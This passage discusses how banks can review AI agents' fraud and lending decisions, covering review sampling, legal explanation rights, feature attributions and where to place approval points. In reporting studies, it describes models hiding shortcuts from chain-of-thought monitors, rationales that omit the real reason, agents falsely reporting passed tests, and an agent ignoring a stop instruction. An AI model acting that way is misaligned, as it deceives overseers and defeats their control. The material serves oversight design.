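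Comparing the two reviews can give a rough estimate of how many errors both missed. Suppose the first reviewers corrected 12 of the agent's errors in a sample of cases, and the second reviewers found 10 errors in the same sample, including six of those 12. The second group found half of the errors that the first group had found. If it also found half of all the errors, there were 20 in total. Together the two groups found 16, so both missed about four. The first reviewers' catch rate would be 12 out of 20, or 60%.

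This calculation assumes that the reviewers work independently and that an error one of them finds is no easier for the other to find. But some errors are obvious and others are nearly invisible to everyone, so the number of missed errors is probably higher than calculated. Someone also has to settle the reviewers' disagreements, since the second reviewer can be wrong too.

Blind review also helps identify wrong overrides, which planted errors cannot measure. The bank can include cases where the first reviewer rejected the agent's recommendation, and check whether a fresh investigation supports the reviewer or the agent. This is especially useful when a loan officer has turned down an applicant the agent would have approved, because there will be no repayment record to check that decision against.

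A blind review of 1,000 cases takes about 500 hours at half an hour per case. A bank could spread this over a year by reviewing around 20 cases a week, which would also give its reviewers regular practice at investigating without an agent.

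## Explaining a decision to the reviewer and to the customer

A bank may have to explain the same decision to people who need different things, so a single text written by the agent is unlikely to work for everyone. The loan officer who reviews Ortega's file has to find mistakes, so an explanation helps most if it exposes the weak points in the agent's work. If the lender refuses Ortega, he needs specific, true reasons so that he can correct an error or apply again with a better chance. Dunning wants to know why she can't use her money, but the law may require the bank to keep part of the answer from her.

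### Reasons for a refused applicant in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which prohibits discrimination in lending, entitles applicants to reasons when a US lender refuses them credit. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator for consumer finance, sets out the details in Regulation B. The CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* requires a lender to tell an applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If the lender refuses, it must send an adverse action notice that states the specific reasons or tells the applicant how to get them. It can't just cite its internal policies or the applicant's failure to reach a qualifying score.

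Ortega may have to ask why the lender refused him. If the lender treats the van loan as business credit, it can tell him about the refusal orally and tell him about his right to reasons when he applies instead of when it turns him down.

The official commentary, CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, requires reasons that "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If a lender uses both a scoring system and human judgment, the reasons must come from the part the applicant failed. Ortega's default score of 0.07 was within the lender's limit of 0.08, but he failed the debt check because the agent used a monthly income of $4,100. Software that always took its reasons from the classifier would send him a false notice, even if it described the classifier perfectly.

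The commentary has no category for an agent. When a lender relies on judgment, the reasons must relate to what "the person making the decision" actually reviewed, but here an agent chose the income figure. The safest reading is that the general requirement of accuracy covers whatever the agent relied on. Under an appendix to the regulation, reprinted by CustomsMobile, a lender also can't just tick the closest reason on a standard form if it actually used a different one.

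But a notice can meet all these requirements and still be of little use to Ortega. The commentary doesn't require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against him. "Excessive obligations in relation to income" would be a true reason, but it wouldn't reveal that the agent used $4,100, or that the $4,200 on his tax return would have passed.

The CFPB withdrew two circulars on these notices on 12 May 2025, one about complex algorithms and one about the sample forms (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). The regulation and the commentary remain in force, so a lender still can't excuse a vague notice by saying that its model is too complicated to explain. Lawyers can continue to use the withdrawn circulars in litigation, according to the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025).

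Regulation B changed in July 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) lists three changes, none of them to the notices. One removes the "effects test", under which a lending practice could be unlawful because of its unequal effects, even without intent to discriminate. Its removal makes accurate reasons in the notices more important. If an agent refuses an applicant partly because of his neighborhood, he now has fewer ways to challenge the result under this regulation, and he has no reason to try if the notice omits the neighborhood.

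### The right to an explanation in the European Union

In Frankfurt, Ortega could ask for more, because Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in the solely automated decisions that Article 22 covers. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in February 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of the agency's automated credit assessment.

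The Court held that the customer could demand a concise, understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this standard. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

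This kind of explanation would help Ortega much more than the US notice. The lender could tell him that it would have approved the loan at a monthly income of about $4,120. He would see that his tax return shows a higher income and could ask why the agent didn't use the return.

Article 15 of the GDPR helps the customer less when a loan officer takes a real part in the decision, because the decision is then no longer solely automated. Article 86 of the AI Act fills some of this gap. It applies when a deployer, such as a lender, bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system and the decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can require the lender to explain clearly the system's role and the main elements of the decision, even if an officer signed the refusal.

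Lenders probably won't have to comply with Article 86 before December 2027, since the article depends on the rules that define high-risk systems. It also gives Dunning no right to an explanation if the agent that froze her account only detects fraud.

### What a bank may not tell a customer under suspicion

US law bars banks and their staff from telling anyone involved in a transaction that the bank has reported it as suspicious. It also bars them from revealing any information that would show whether a report exists. Even truthfully telling a customer that there is no report is risky, because customers could then take a refusal to answer as a "yes". The UK and the EU have similar bans on tipping off suspects, who might otherwise move their money or destroy evidence.

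The ban covers only the report, so the bank can still discuss the underlying facts. An employee can tell Dunning that the bank held her payment because it was unusually large and came from a new phone, and can ask her who the payee is. But no general rule requires the bank to explain the freeze. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act applies to credit, so the bank doesn't have to send an adverse action notice when it freezes a checking account.

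Confidentiality also affects what the agent should be able to read. If one agent investigates the alert, drafts the report and then writes to Dunning, it has access to the report while writing the letter, and a sentence that reveals confidential information could break the law. A bank can reduce this risk by having a separate system write the letter from a short list of facts that an employee has cleared for disclosure.

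If the draft report describes a phone call that never took place, Dunning can't point this out, because she will never see the report. The reviewer is the last person who can correct the error before the report reaches the authorities, and so needs the fullest explanation.

### What a second look must be able to change

A right to contest a decision is of little use if the person reconsidering it can't change what led to it. Ortega might argue that the agent used the wrong income figure, that it ignored a signed contract for next year's work, or that the lender should make an exception for someone who missed the limit by about $20 a month. An officer who can only confirm that $1,441 is 35.1% of $4,100 will refuse him again, so the second reviewer must be able to replace the figure, add a document and depart from the policy.

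Rerunning the agent on the same documents wouldn't be a proper second review either, because the agent would often repeat its mistake. The second reviewer should start from Ortega's objection and the original documents.

In Dunning's case, the second reviewer must be able to lift the freeze, release or cancel the payment, and refund the late fee on her mortgage. The reviewer must also be able to correct any fraud flag or risk rating the agent left on her record. The bank can't take back a report it has filed, but it can send the authorities a corrected one.

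### How a score becomes a list of reasons

Methods such as SHAP calculate feature attributions with a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the gains of a group among its members:

*φᵢ* = Σ [ |*S*|! × (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! ÷ *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

Here *φᵢ* is the share of the score attributed to input *i*, and *n* is the number of inputs. The sum runs over every set *S* of the other inputs, including the empty set, and |*S*| is the size of the set. The value *v*(*S*) is the classifier's average prediction when the inputs in *S* are fixed at the applicant's values and the others vary as they do among a comparison group of applicants. The formula therefore measures how much fixing input *i* changes this prediction, averaged over every order in which the inputs could be fixed.

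Suppose a simplified version of the classifier that scored Ortega has three inputs. It predicts a 4% chance of default for the average applicant and 7% for Ortega, so the attributions have to account for the difference of three percentage points.

| Order in which the classifier learns the inputs | Prediction (%) | Income | Debts | Repayment history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, debts, history | 4 → 5 → 10 → 7 | +1 | +5 | −3 |
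| Income, history, debts | 4 → 5 → 4 → 7 | +1 | +3 | −1 |
| Debts, income, history | 4 → 7 → 10 → 7 | +3 | +3 | −3 |
| Debts, history, income | 4 → 7 → 4 → 7 | +3 | +3 | −3 |
| History, income, debts | 4 → 3 → 4 → 7 | +1 | +3 | −1 |
| History, debts, income | 4 → 3 → 4 → 7 | +3 | +1 | −1 |
| **Average** | | **+2** | **+3** | **−2** |

The effect of Ortega's debts depends on which inputs the classifier already has. They add five points when they come right after his modest income, but only one when they come right after his record of always paying on time. On average, his debts add three points, his income adds two, and his repayment history subtracts two. With 18 inputs, as in Tiwari's CredWise, there would be 262,144 sets to evaluate, but a version called TreeSHAP uses the structure of tree-based classifiers to calculate exact values quickly.

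If the lender's limit were 5%, this score alone would lead to a refusal. The lender would rank the inputs that raised the risk and turn each into a sentence, so Ortega's notice would cite his debts first and his income second. It would leave out his repayment history, which helped him. According to the CFPB's commentary, listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help an applicant.

The reasons can change with the comparison group. The commentary accepts a comparison with all applicants or with those who only just passed, as well as any other method that gives substantially similar results. If people who only just passed owe nearly as much as Ortega but earn more, income would move to the top of his list of reasons. Either list could be accurate, but they would suggest different ways for him to improve his next application.

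Some inputs make poor reasons for a decision even if the attribution is correct. CredWise uses the loan's interest rate and sub-grade, both of which reflect Lending Club's own earlier assessment of the borrower. Telling an applicant that the lender refused him because of his sub-grade would therefore not explain why it considered him risky.

Attributions can be very stable even when many of the decisions are wrong. Tiwari found that the ranking of CredWise's inputs by importance barely changed between 2017 and 2018, with a correlation of 0.996. This shows that the classifier used the same information in both years, but it still wrongly flagged a third of the borrowers who repaid.

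### An explained score and an unexplained decision

Feature attribution begins after the agent has made some of its most important choices. It can show that an income of $4,100 raised Ortega's score by two points, but not why the agent used $4,100 instead of $4,200, or what the agent would have found in a record it never requested.

An attribution may even point away from the agent's decision. In the cash-out that Sharma's agent wrongly cleared, the two largest attributions, the receiving account's opening balance and an anomaly score, both pointed toward fraud. The anomaly score measures how much a payment differs from normal ones, but not in what way. The agent saw both attributions but cleared the payment because it resembled a legitimate one. A reviewer who saw only the attributions would have understood the classifier's score of 0.677 well, but not why the agent decided to release the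 money.

To explain an agent's decision, the bank has to cover each step that could have changed the outcome. For Ortega, it has to cover the three possible income figures and why the agent chose one of them, the classifier's score, the debt calculation, and the choice to refuse him instead of offering $17,000. Software can report the score and the calculation exactly. For the other steps, the reviewer depends on the agent's own explanation.

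### When a rationale leaves out the real reason

Sharma's agent wrote coherent rationales for its wrong decisions, but they at least seem to have cited the evidence that misled it. An unfaithful rationale is harder to deal with because it gives a plausible reason that did not produce the decision. A reviewer can check every statement in it and still not find the cause.

A bank can test for this by changing one input and running the agent again. Suppose the agent refuses Ortega and cites his income. Because a language model can give different answers to the same question, the tester first runs the original file 20 times and gets 18 refusals. The tester then raises the income in every document to $4,600, well above the limit, and gets 17 refusals, so income evidently had little effect. If the tester restores the original income, changes Ortega's address to one in another neighborhood and gets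 only five refusals, the agent has been reacting to something missing from its rationale.

The test has some pitfalls. If the tester changes the tax return but not the bank statements, the agent may refuse Ortega because the documents no longer match. If his income and his default score were each bad enough for a refusal, correcting only one would change nothing, even though it belonged in the rationale. An agent that sees a different address may also run different searches. The tester can repeat the experiment with the original search results to find out whether the address affected the search or the final judgment.

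AI developers use similar tests on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI study by Guan, Wang and colleagues, includes such interventions among three types of test for whether written reasoning lets an observer detect misbehavior. In *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, Dhoot planted hints in questions for 11 models from six families. The models often followed simple hints without acknowledging them, but rarely did so when using the hint required calculation.

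This suggests that written reasoning is a better guide to some parts of a loan decision than to others. An agent probably has to write out the steps to compare three income figures and work out a debt ratio, but it can react to a surname or a postal code without any steps, so these could influence the result without appearing in the written reasoning. Dhoot also found that how easily a hint sways a model doesn't correlate with how often the model conceals the hint's influence. A lender that has shown its agent is hard to sway therefore still needs to test whether the agent discloses the influences that remain.

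### What happens when training punishes the wording

Trying to improve what a model writes can make its reasoning less informative. In October 2026, Dragan and Popa described Google's approach to the safety of its new model in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. The accompanying *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any released model, that penalized shortcuts, which are ways of earning a good grade without doing the task properly. The penalty also applied to the model's written reasoning.

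*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes results from a model trained with a penalty on its reasoning. Terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% at the end. In a comparable run without the penalty, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty is the likely cause.

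Anyone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half. If the signs in the solutions track the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there would have been about 126 at the end, and the number left unmentioned would have risen from 11 to about 46.

A bank could create the same problem by training an agent on its reviewers' approvals. If reviewers reject every rationale that mentions an applicant's neighborhood, the agent can earn more approvals by ignoring the neighborhood or by no longer mentioning it, and the approvals won't show which it did. The agent's reasoning may not show this either, even if the bank trains only on the final rationale. In early experiments on simple tasks, *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* found that penalizing a model for mentioning something in its output can also remove it from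 the reasoning, even when the model still relies on it.

It is safer for the bank to keep the customer's neighborhood out of the agent's inputs, where the law and the task allow, and to judge the agent by how its decisions change in tests. Reviewers should still report bad rationales, but the bank should use those reports to find faults in the data and the procedure instead of rewarding better wording.

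### Whether explanations help fraud analysts

Two experiments with the same three professional fraud analysts tested feature attributions on real online purchases. The merchant's classifier automatically approved low-risk purchases and rejected high-risk ones, and the analysts judged those in between. *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) reports the first experiment, in which the analysts saw only the transaction data at first, then also the classifier's score, and finally also the six largest attributions from one of three methods.

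The analysts were most accurate without the classifier. Its score made them faster but less accurate, and the attributions seemed to recover some of the lost accuracy. But half of the purchases in this experiment were fraudulent, far more than the analysts see at work, and a $10 mistake counted as much as a $1,000 one in the measure of accuracy.

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment under more realistic conditions in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning*. They used the actual fraud rate of 15%, showed the analysts 500 purchases under each condition, and let them escalate a case to a senior colleague. They measured the share of the merchant's possible revenue that was lost to wrong decisions. A missed fraud cost almost four times as much as a wrongly blocked purchase of the same value. They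 also added explanations that listed random inputs and explanations that listed useless inputs, such as the seconds in the time of purchase.

| What the analysts saw | Accuracy, 2021 | Time per case, 2021 | Revenue lost, 2022 | Time per case, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction data | 62% | 60 s | 9.5% | 79 s |
| Data and score | 51% | 45 s | 8.9% | 51 s |
| Data, score and attributions | 57–60% | 43–50 s | 9.7–11.6% | 58–67 s |
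| Data, score and random inputs | – | – | 9.0% | 56 s |
| Data, score and useless inputs | – | – | 9.7% | 62 s |

*The 2022 times include a ten-minute penalty for each escalated case.*

The apparent benefit of attributions disappeared, with no significant change in revenue lost compared with the score alone. Random explanations did about as well as real ones. Two of the three attribution methods made the analysts significantly slower. The slowest added 16 seconds per case, which would come to almost five hours a day for the 1,079 alerts at Dunning's bank.

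The explanations did make the analysts more confident. They reported being sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone and 27% to 36% with attributions. If a bank had asked its reviewers whether they liked the explanations, it would probably have kept them. The analysts also recognized the random and useless explanations as poor, but did not escalate more cases when they saw them.

There were only three analysts, and they saw the conditions in a fixed order, so practice may have affected the results. The 2022 experiment also measured the merchant's losses, which barely reflect the trouble a blocked payment causes a customer. It is still the better guide of the two because it was closer to real work, and it gives a bank no reason to expect attributions to help its reviewers find errors.

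An agent's prose rationale may be more persuasive than a list of inputs. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2024) tested prose explanations on 80 online workers who had to decide whether factual claims were true. Those who read a language model's explanation worked faster than those who used search results and were about as accurate overall, but they relied on the explanation too much when it was wrong. Showing arguments for and against each claim reduced this over-reliance, though it didn't make workers significantly more accurate than search results did. The participants weren't fraud investigators, but a reviewer with a rationale and records faces a similar choice about what to read.

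### What the reviewer's screen should show

Suppose Dunning's reviewer sees the following summary. The payee's account is 19 days old and has received money from four unconnected customers. The payment is more than three times Dunning's previous maximum and came from a newly registered phone. The pattern matches a mule account, and the agent recommends a freeze. The reviewer could confirm nearly every statement and approve the freeze within a minute. A more useful screen would present the case like this:

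| Part of the screen | Content |
|---|---|
| Evidence for a freeze | New payee account with four unconnected senders; unusually large payment; new phone |
| Evidence against | The same pattern fits a new business; one of the two closest past cases was a legitimate landscaper |
| Checks not made | No search beyond 24 months; no call to Dunning; no check on the payee's business |
| Sources | Links to the account history, the payee's transactions and both past cases |

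The list of missing checks is the part most likely to spare Dunning a disrupted weekend, because the reviewer can use it to decide what to do next. The summary is misleading about what the agent checked, since $1,900 was her maximum only within the period it searched.

The agent shouldn't write the list of checks it missed, because if it never considered searching further back, it won't report that omission. Ordinary software can compare the agent's searches with a list of checks that investigators have drawn up for each type of alert. The evidence against the recommendation is harder to produce, because an agent that has already decided on a freeze may offer only weak objections. The bank could have a separate model, which hasn't seen the first agent's conclusion, write the case for releasing the payment.

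In interviews with Amarasinghe and colleagues, analysts in the 2022 experiment asked for more context, such as whether the highlighted inputs were accurate and how they compared with past decisions. They also wanted the screen to direct them to the relevant parts of a transaction so they wouldn't have to read all of it. This would save time, but if the agent chooses what to highlight, a reviewer may never look at the parts it overlooked.

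The order of the information may also matter. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested designs that make people think before accepting an AI's advice, for example by asking for their own decision first. These designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations alone did, but participants rated the most effective ones lowest. For Dunning's alert, the screen could show the evidence first and reveal the recommendation after the reviewer records a provisional view. This takes longer, and a reviewer with two minutes per alert may enter a guess just to see the recommendation.

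A bank can test which screen works better by planting errors and randomly assigning each one to a reviewer who sees the summary or to one who sees the fuller version. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 50% to 70%, it would need about 90 planted errors for each screen. It should also test correct recommendations, because a screen that lists objections to every freeze may lead reviewers to release payments that the agent was right to stop.

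## Where in a case to place the review points

A good screen helps Dunning only if her reviewer sees it in time to act on it. A review point is a moment in a case when a person can examine the work and change its course. Many banks put one at the end, as ING does with mortgage applications, but a bank can also put them earlier or later.

By the time the agent recommends freezing Dunning's account, it has already searched 24 months of her history and missed the roofer. It may also have texted her to ask whether she approved the payment. If a criminal registered the new phone, the text went to them, and they can answer "yes" and now know that the bank is investigating. In Ortega's case, the agent may have spent a week waiting for a document it didn't need, and the seller may have found another buyer for the van.

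An agent's closing summary doesn't make up for a late review, because it can leave out or misstate what the agent did. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared coding agents' final reports with logs of their actions in more than 5,000 sessions. The average report mentioned about 9% of the agent's actions. Any short report has to omit most of them, but some reports also said that all tests had passed when the agent had run none. The further an agent had departed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of the work. A fraud agent that reported this way might list a check on the payee's business that it had planned but never made.

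### How errors add up over a case

Suppose an agent works through ten steps, each 98% reliable, and its errors are independent. About 82% of cases (0.98¹⁰) would have no errors. A bank that tested each step separately would see an error rate of 2%, but about 18% of its cases would contain at least one error. If a final check catches 60% of those cases, about 7% of all cases would still contain an error.

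A second check after the fifth step, with the same catch rate, would bring this down to about 5%. The improvement is modest because the early check can't catch mistakes the agent hasn't made yet. The early check is useful mainly because it can catch a mistake before the agent builds on it or acts on it.

Real errors are often correlated. If the agent opens the wrong customer's records, all ten steps can fail together. In the extreme case, every error falls in the same 2% of cases, and the other 98% are free of error. But an early error can also cause later ones. If each step is 98% reliable when everything before it was right, 82% of cases are free of error, but the faulty ones contain several wrong results that are consistent with one another. Ortega's income, debt ratio and default score would all fit together, so the file would look sound.

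Reviewers' errors can be correlated too. If two reviewers each catch 60% of faulty cases and their errors are independent, about 3% of all cases would still be faulty after both reviews. If they read the same file and miss the same faults, the second review adds nothing and 7% remain faulty.

### Approving the plan and checking the evidence

The earliest review point is the agent's plan. Dunning's reviewer would see that the agent plans to search 24 months of history, check the payee's links and compare past cases. The reviewer could extend the search and add a phone call. This review might take a minute, and a bank could save most of that time by approving a standard plan for each type of alert.

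Approving a plan isn't enough, though, because the agent may depart from it. The coding agents that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied abandoned an average of 28% of their planned steps. Even so, experienced developers treat a plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent will do, according to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026). A bank that approves plans also needs software to compare them with what the agent does.

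People are not especially good at correcting plans either. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 participants used a simulated assistant for tasks such as making payments and planning trips. One plan put two transactions into a single step, so the agent missed one of them. Letting participants edit the plan raised the success rate on this task from zero to between 10% and 13%, so most of them didn't fix the problem. On three tasks with perfect plans, participants' edits made the plans slightly worse on average. A fraud investigator who knows what a complete search looks like may do better.

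The next possible review point comes after the agent has collected its evidence but before it makes a recommendation. Ortega's loan officer could then compare the three income figures and choose one without anchoring on a proposed refusal. The drawback is that someone has to interrupt other work and then return to the case later.

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, measured when checks during a task save time. Their model weighs the time a check takes against the expected time to find an error later and redo the work. In an experiment with 48 participants, checks placed by the model cut the average time per task by 13.5% compared with a single check at the end. The saving was about 29% for early errors and 2% for errors in the middle, but for late errors the extra checks added 4.5% to the time. This supports checking evidence early, because later steps depend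 on it. However, the model assumes that people recognize a wrong result whenever they check, and it counts only time.

A bank can't assume that reviewers will notice an agent's errors. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants supervising agents ran tests and inspected outputs but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although they found far more defects on some than on others. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies in which people missed errors in long lists of an agent's steps. A redesigned display made them more confident, especially when they were wrong.

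### Approving single actions

An approval gate can also be placed before a single action. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends this when the next action is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the agent's usual scope. The reviewer sees a short request, such as "Freeze this account?", and can answer within seconds. If there are many requests, reviewers stop reading them. A request can also look harmless when the problem lies in an earlier step.

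Most of the evidence on approval prompts comes from outside banking. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of these commands are probably safe, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness. Anthropic therefore tested 1,053 paid participants by replacing one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. They caught about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. *Waypoint* (2026) cites a similar pattern over longer periods, in which developers who saw more agent-written code approved more of it and commented less.

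Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, gave 113 people without software backgrounds a simulated assistant that took 18 actions in a day. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group was asked to approve every action, and another only those a model had flagged. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for categories such as spending money. This group chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, so the assistant still referred most decisions to them.

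Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested whether a better prompt helps when the harm builds over several steps. In one scenario, a user allows the agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice data into a file, then asks to send that file to the auditor. Both the tool and the recipient are permitted, so nothing in the request looks wrong. Eighty volunteers made 960 decisions using one of four screens.

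| Study and condition | Harmful or unrequested actions that people approved |
|---|---|
| Anthropic: one dangerous command among routine prompts | 86.4% |
| Yan: approval of every action | 40.3% |
| Yan: approval of actions a model flagged | 46.1% |
| Yan: approval where the person's own rule was "ask" | 66.8% |
| Hossain and colleagues: short description of the action | 55.0% |
| Hossain and colleagues: exact details of the action added | 43.3% |
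| Hossain and colleagues: user's instruction and full log added | 32.5% |
| Hossain and colleagues: same facts, with the relevant steps linked | 24.2% |

The rates are not comparable between studies, partly because Yan's unrequested actions include calling the airport to confirm a flight, which few people would mind. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, participants clearly gave fewer unsafe approvals when they had more information, but the median decision took 33 seconds with the linked evidence, compared with 16 with the short description, and they also approved slightly fewer legitimate requests. The difference between the last two screens could be due to chance. When a violation depended on a chain of steps, participants approved 7 of 30 with either screen.

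In Anthropic's test, an automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. The testers had caught only six of the 116 it let through, so using both would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%. Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing most prompts with the automated check, and none of the testers' own work was at risk. Even so, the small gain from adding human review is a warning for banks that count on a person to catch whatever their software misses.

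Users of Anthropic's coding agent reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of permission prompts. People evidently think harder about plans, but they don't necessarily find more errors in them, since they may reject a plan because they have changed their minds about what they want.

### Reviewing the decision and its consequences

The reviewer cannot weigh the whole case until final approval. Review at that point takes a lot of work if the reviewer repeats the investigation instead of relying on the evidence the agent selected.

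A bank can instead let the agent schedule an action that takes effect after a delay unless someone cancels it. This takes little reviewer time because most actions go ahead without intervention. But if nobody looks at the queue on a Thursday night, the freeze happens two hours later without review. A delay works better when the bank uses it to ask someone who knows the answer. Before refusing Ortega, the lender could send him the $4,100 figure and give him three days to correct it. A bank shouldn't give a suspected criminal the same warning before a freeze.

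Reviewing a sample of cases afterwards takes even less work and can reveal patterns across cases, but it comes too late to prevent permanent harm. It is still essential for closed alerts because, of the agent's two main kinds of mistake, a wrongly closed alert is harder to notice than a wrongly frozen account. Dunning calls the bank on Friday morning if the agent wrongly freezes her account, but there is usually no customer to complain when it wrongly closes an alert about money laundering. Even a fraud victim may take weeks to notice a missing payment.

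Relying on complaints can mislead a bank about the agent's mistakes. Suppose the agent wrongly freezes 20 accounts and wrongly closes 20 alerts in a month. The bank hears about 18 of the freezes and four of the closures. It concludes that the agent is too strict and makes the agent close more alerts, which adds to the mistakes that nobody reports. Reviewing a sample of closed alerts would correct this impression, though the bank still has to decide which ones to examine.

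Stopping the whole system is the last resort, for failures large enough to show up in totals such as the number of freezes per hour. The stop must work without the agent's cooperation. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and kept going when she told it to stop. A bank should therefore be able to cut off the agent's access to its tools. The bank also needs people to take over, because after a stop Dunning's bank would still have 1,079 alerts a day and accounts that the agent had already frozen.

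### A rule for placing review points

In an interview in *Agentic AI in Banking* (Vorster, 2026), Rachael Hadaway, a vice president at the decision software company FICO, sorts decisions by how easy they are to undo and how much impact they have. She would often let an agent act alone when an action is easy to undo and has little impact, and keep people in charge when it is hard to undo and has a large impact. A bank can correct a wrongly declined payment within minutes, but a wrongful account closure can take weeks to reverse.

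Two more things matter: the cost of waiting, and whether the reviewer can see the error at all. A review point before an action is worth having if:

*p* × *c* × *H* > *R* + *W*

Here *p* is the chance that the proposed action is wrong, and *c* is the share of wrong actions a reviewer would catch at that point. *H* is the harm that would remain after the bank corrected the mistake, so it is small for reversible actions. *R* is the cost of the reviewer's time, and *W* is the cost of waiting, including any losses in the meantime. If reviewers also block correct actions, the harm from blocking them belongs on the right-hand side too.

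Suppose 20% of proposed freezes are wrong and each wrongful freeze does $300 of lasting harm. A reviewer who spends 20 minutes on the case and calls the customer might catch 70% of the mistakes, at a cost of $15 per case. The review prevents an average of 0.2 × 0.7 × $300 = $42 of harm, so it is worth doing if waiting costs less than $27. If the reviewer spends the same time rereading the agent's file and catches only 20% of the mistakes, the review prevents $12 of harm, which is less than its $15 cost. The bank has to include harm to Dunning in this calculation, even though she bears it herself.

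For the two cases, the rule suggests the following:

| Action | Harm left after correction | Could a reviewer see the error? | Placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold Dunning's payment | Her builder gets paid late | Yes, by calling her | Agent acts alone; a person checks the next morning |
| Freeze her account | Missed mortgage payment, weekend without a card | Yes, by calling her | Approval before the freeze |
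| Close the alert and release the payment | The $6,400 may be gone | Sometimes, with a wider search | Approval for large payments; a sample of the rest |
| File a report | The authorities keep it | Yes, against the original records | Approval before filing |
| Choose Ortega's income figure | Little, if found before the decision | Yes, with all three figures and their sources | Evidence check before the debt calculation |
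| Refuse the loan | He may lose the van | Yes, if he can respond | Approval before the refusal |
| Approve the loan | The lender can't take it back | Partly, from the original documents | Approval before the offer |

The bank can avoid most of the harm to Dunning by choosing an action that is easier to reverse. Its system had already held the $6,400 when the alert opened. The agent could keep that hold overnight and hold any other payments to new payees, while her mortgage payment goes through and her card keeps working. On Friday morning, a reviewer can call the number the bank had before the new phone appeared. If a criminal is already moving money to her existing payees, however, waiting until morning could increase the losses, and the bank may have to freeze the account first and review it immediately afterwards.

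In Ortega's case, the most useful review point comes well before the final decision, while the officer can still choose the $4,200 figure from Ortega's tax return. At a later review, the officer would be checking a calculation already based on $4,100.

### Limiting what the agent can do

A bank can block an action instead of reviewing it, by setting a permission limit that software outside the agent enforces. For example, the investigating agent might be able to hold a payment but not freeze an account, or to release payments only up to $500. Unlike a reviewer, the limit does not become less reliable over a long day of cases.

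*Authority-Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* (2026) argues that an instruction in the agent's prompt is not a limit of this kind if the same model also controls how the agent acts. *Context Is Not Authority* (2026) adds that each action needs its own prior authorization, however relevant the agent's information is. Under that rule, a reviewer's approval to freeze Dunning's account would not also allow the agent to report her.

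An agent working within limits can still make any mistake that its permissions allow, such as releasing ten payments of $450 to the same mule account. A limit on totals would stop this, but someone has to think of it in advance. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracks where the contents of each file came from, so it can block a permitted action that would complete a forbidden sequence. It detected 89% of violations in their tests and reduced harmful effects from 43% to 5% for one agent.

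Strict limits also take work to maintain, and people loosen them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes isolating the agent's tools as safe but laborious, because developers have to configure each new capability. By June 2026, almost half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without asking, and nearly all of those rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. The same can happen in regulated finance, where *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) reports that agents ended up using accounts with far more permissions than any single task required. Someone outside the team that clears a bank's alerts should therefore decide when to widen an agent's permissions.

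The strongest argument for replacing review with limits on the agent's powers is that the agent's explanations are unreliable. A reviewer protects the customer only by telling wrong actions from right ones. If the reviewer depends on the agent's rationale, and the rationale may omit the real reason, approval adds no protection. Han calls approval "performative" when nobody can follow the agent's reasoning or reproduce its decision. On this view, the bank should withdraw any power whose use it can't verify.

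This argument is sound for actions that a person can judge only by reading the agent's explanation, but weaker where independent evidence exists. The person reviewing Dunning's case doesn't need to trust the agent's rationale, because they can check by phone whether she hired a builder. Withdrawing the agent's power to freeze accounts could also let a real thief empty one overnight, before anyone at the bank came to work.

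In lending, barring the agent from refusing applicants may only move the problem to the loan officer, who can still refuse Ortega by relying on the agent's figure of $4,100.

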